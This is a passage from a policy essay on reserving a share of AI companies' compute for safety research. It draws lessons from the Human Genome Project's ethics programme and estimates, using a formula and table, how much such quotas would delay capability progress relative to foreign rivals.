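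Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, argued that the programme mostly funded academic articles, with no clear route to policymakers. In one of her examples, the programme gave eight institutions $1 million to study how to introduce a test for carriers of cystic fibrosis, and they began work in 1992. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, and most of the debate about its use had died down. Hanna did credit these studies with encouraging other medical researchers to examine the psychological effects of testing.

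The programme also struggled to stay independent of the scientists it studied. The chair of its working group, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned book on genetics and behaviour. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy had limits. Andrews later reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The working group no longer existed by 1997.

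Dolan and colleagues give the research partial credit for a 2008 law against genetic discrimination, for policies on sharing genetic data, and for evidence the Supreme Court used in ruling on gene patents. They work in the field, and two of them are at a centre that the programme funds. Nobody knows which of these changes would have happened anyway. The programme more clearly created a field, as Dolan and colleagues write that there was almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies before it.

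AI safety researchers depend even more on the organisation they study, because they often need its models as well as its money. A reserved share would protect their compute but would not give them the power to delay a release. They have one advantage over the genome scholars, which is that a method that makes a model safer can help as soon as the company adopts it, without a new law.

### Results, researchers and rivals

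A quota measures spending rather than results. A compute minimum also gives managers a reason to prefer safety projects that use many chips over those that mainly need careful thought. The AI Futures Project accepts that the share of money or compute spent on safety is a poor substitute for measuring danger. It would prefer a legal limit on risk, such as at most a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside experts judging each company. Companies could then choose whatever precautions worked best.

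But a risk limit depends on judgements that companies would try to influence and that a government could use to punish a company it disliked. Chip-hours are easier to verify. The group also admits that a limit on near-term risk might do little for long-term safety research, the work most likely to lose compute when customers want more. So a reserved share could be useful alongside a risk limit.

There may also be too few good researchers to use a large share well. If safety's share of Anthropic's compute rose from 4 to 25 percent, its safety teams would have about six times as many chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, the same amount of labour would then produce only 2.3 times as much progress. Companies could raise the share gradually or, as the AI Futures Project allows, donate compute to non-profits, many of which have people but too few chips. Part of the money could also go to training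 newcomers, as 18 percent of the genome programme's budget does.

A gradual start conflicts with Gan's finding that safety compute is most valuable early. His model doesn't include researchers, so a company in it can move a third of its chips to safety research immediately. In practice, many of those chips might sit idle or run poor experiments. This conflict is a reason to train people and prepare experiments before the most dangerous period begins.

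If only careful companies reserve a share for safety, they may also lose ground to careless rivals. A government could compensate them with cheap compute, though Jensen and colleagues found that favouring the more cautious company improves safety only in some cases. A legal minimum for every company avoids this disadvantage within one country. A company could also keep capability research on schedule by taking the compute for safety from its customers' share, but it would lose revenue that could have paid for more chips. Gan leaves out this effect by treating the supply of chips as given.

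Foreign rivals would remain outside the law. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan's baseline gives a rough idea of how much of that lead different shares would use up. If capability research keeps x percent of compute throughout, the period that normally takes 18 months takes

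12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√(x/50)) months

| Capability research's share | Delay |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.6 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 5% | 15 months |

Moving five percentage points from capability to safety research would double safety's share and cause a delay of less than three weeks. The AI Futures Project's full limits correspond to the 5 percent row, or to the 10 percent row if, as the group assumes, published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Those limits could use up most or all of the year, although the group would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. The danger from foreign rivals is therefore a serious objection to the full limits but a weak one to reserving a modest share for safety.
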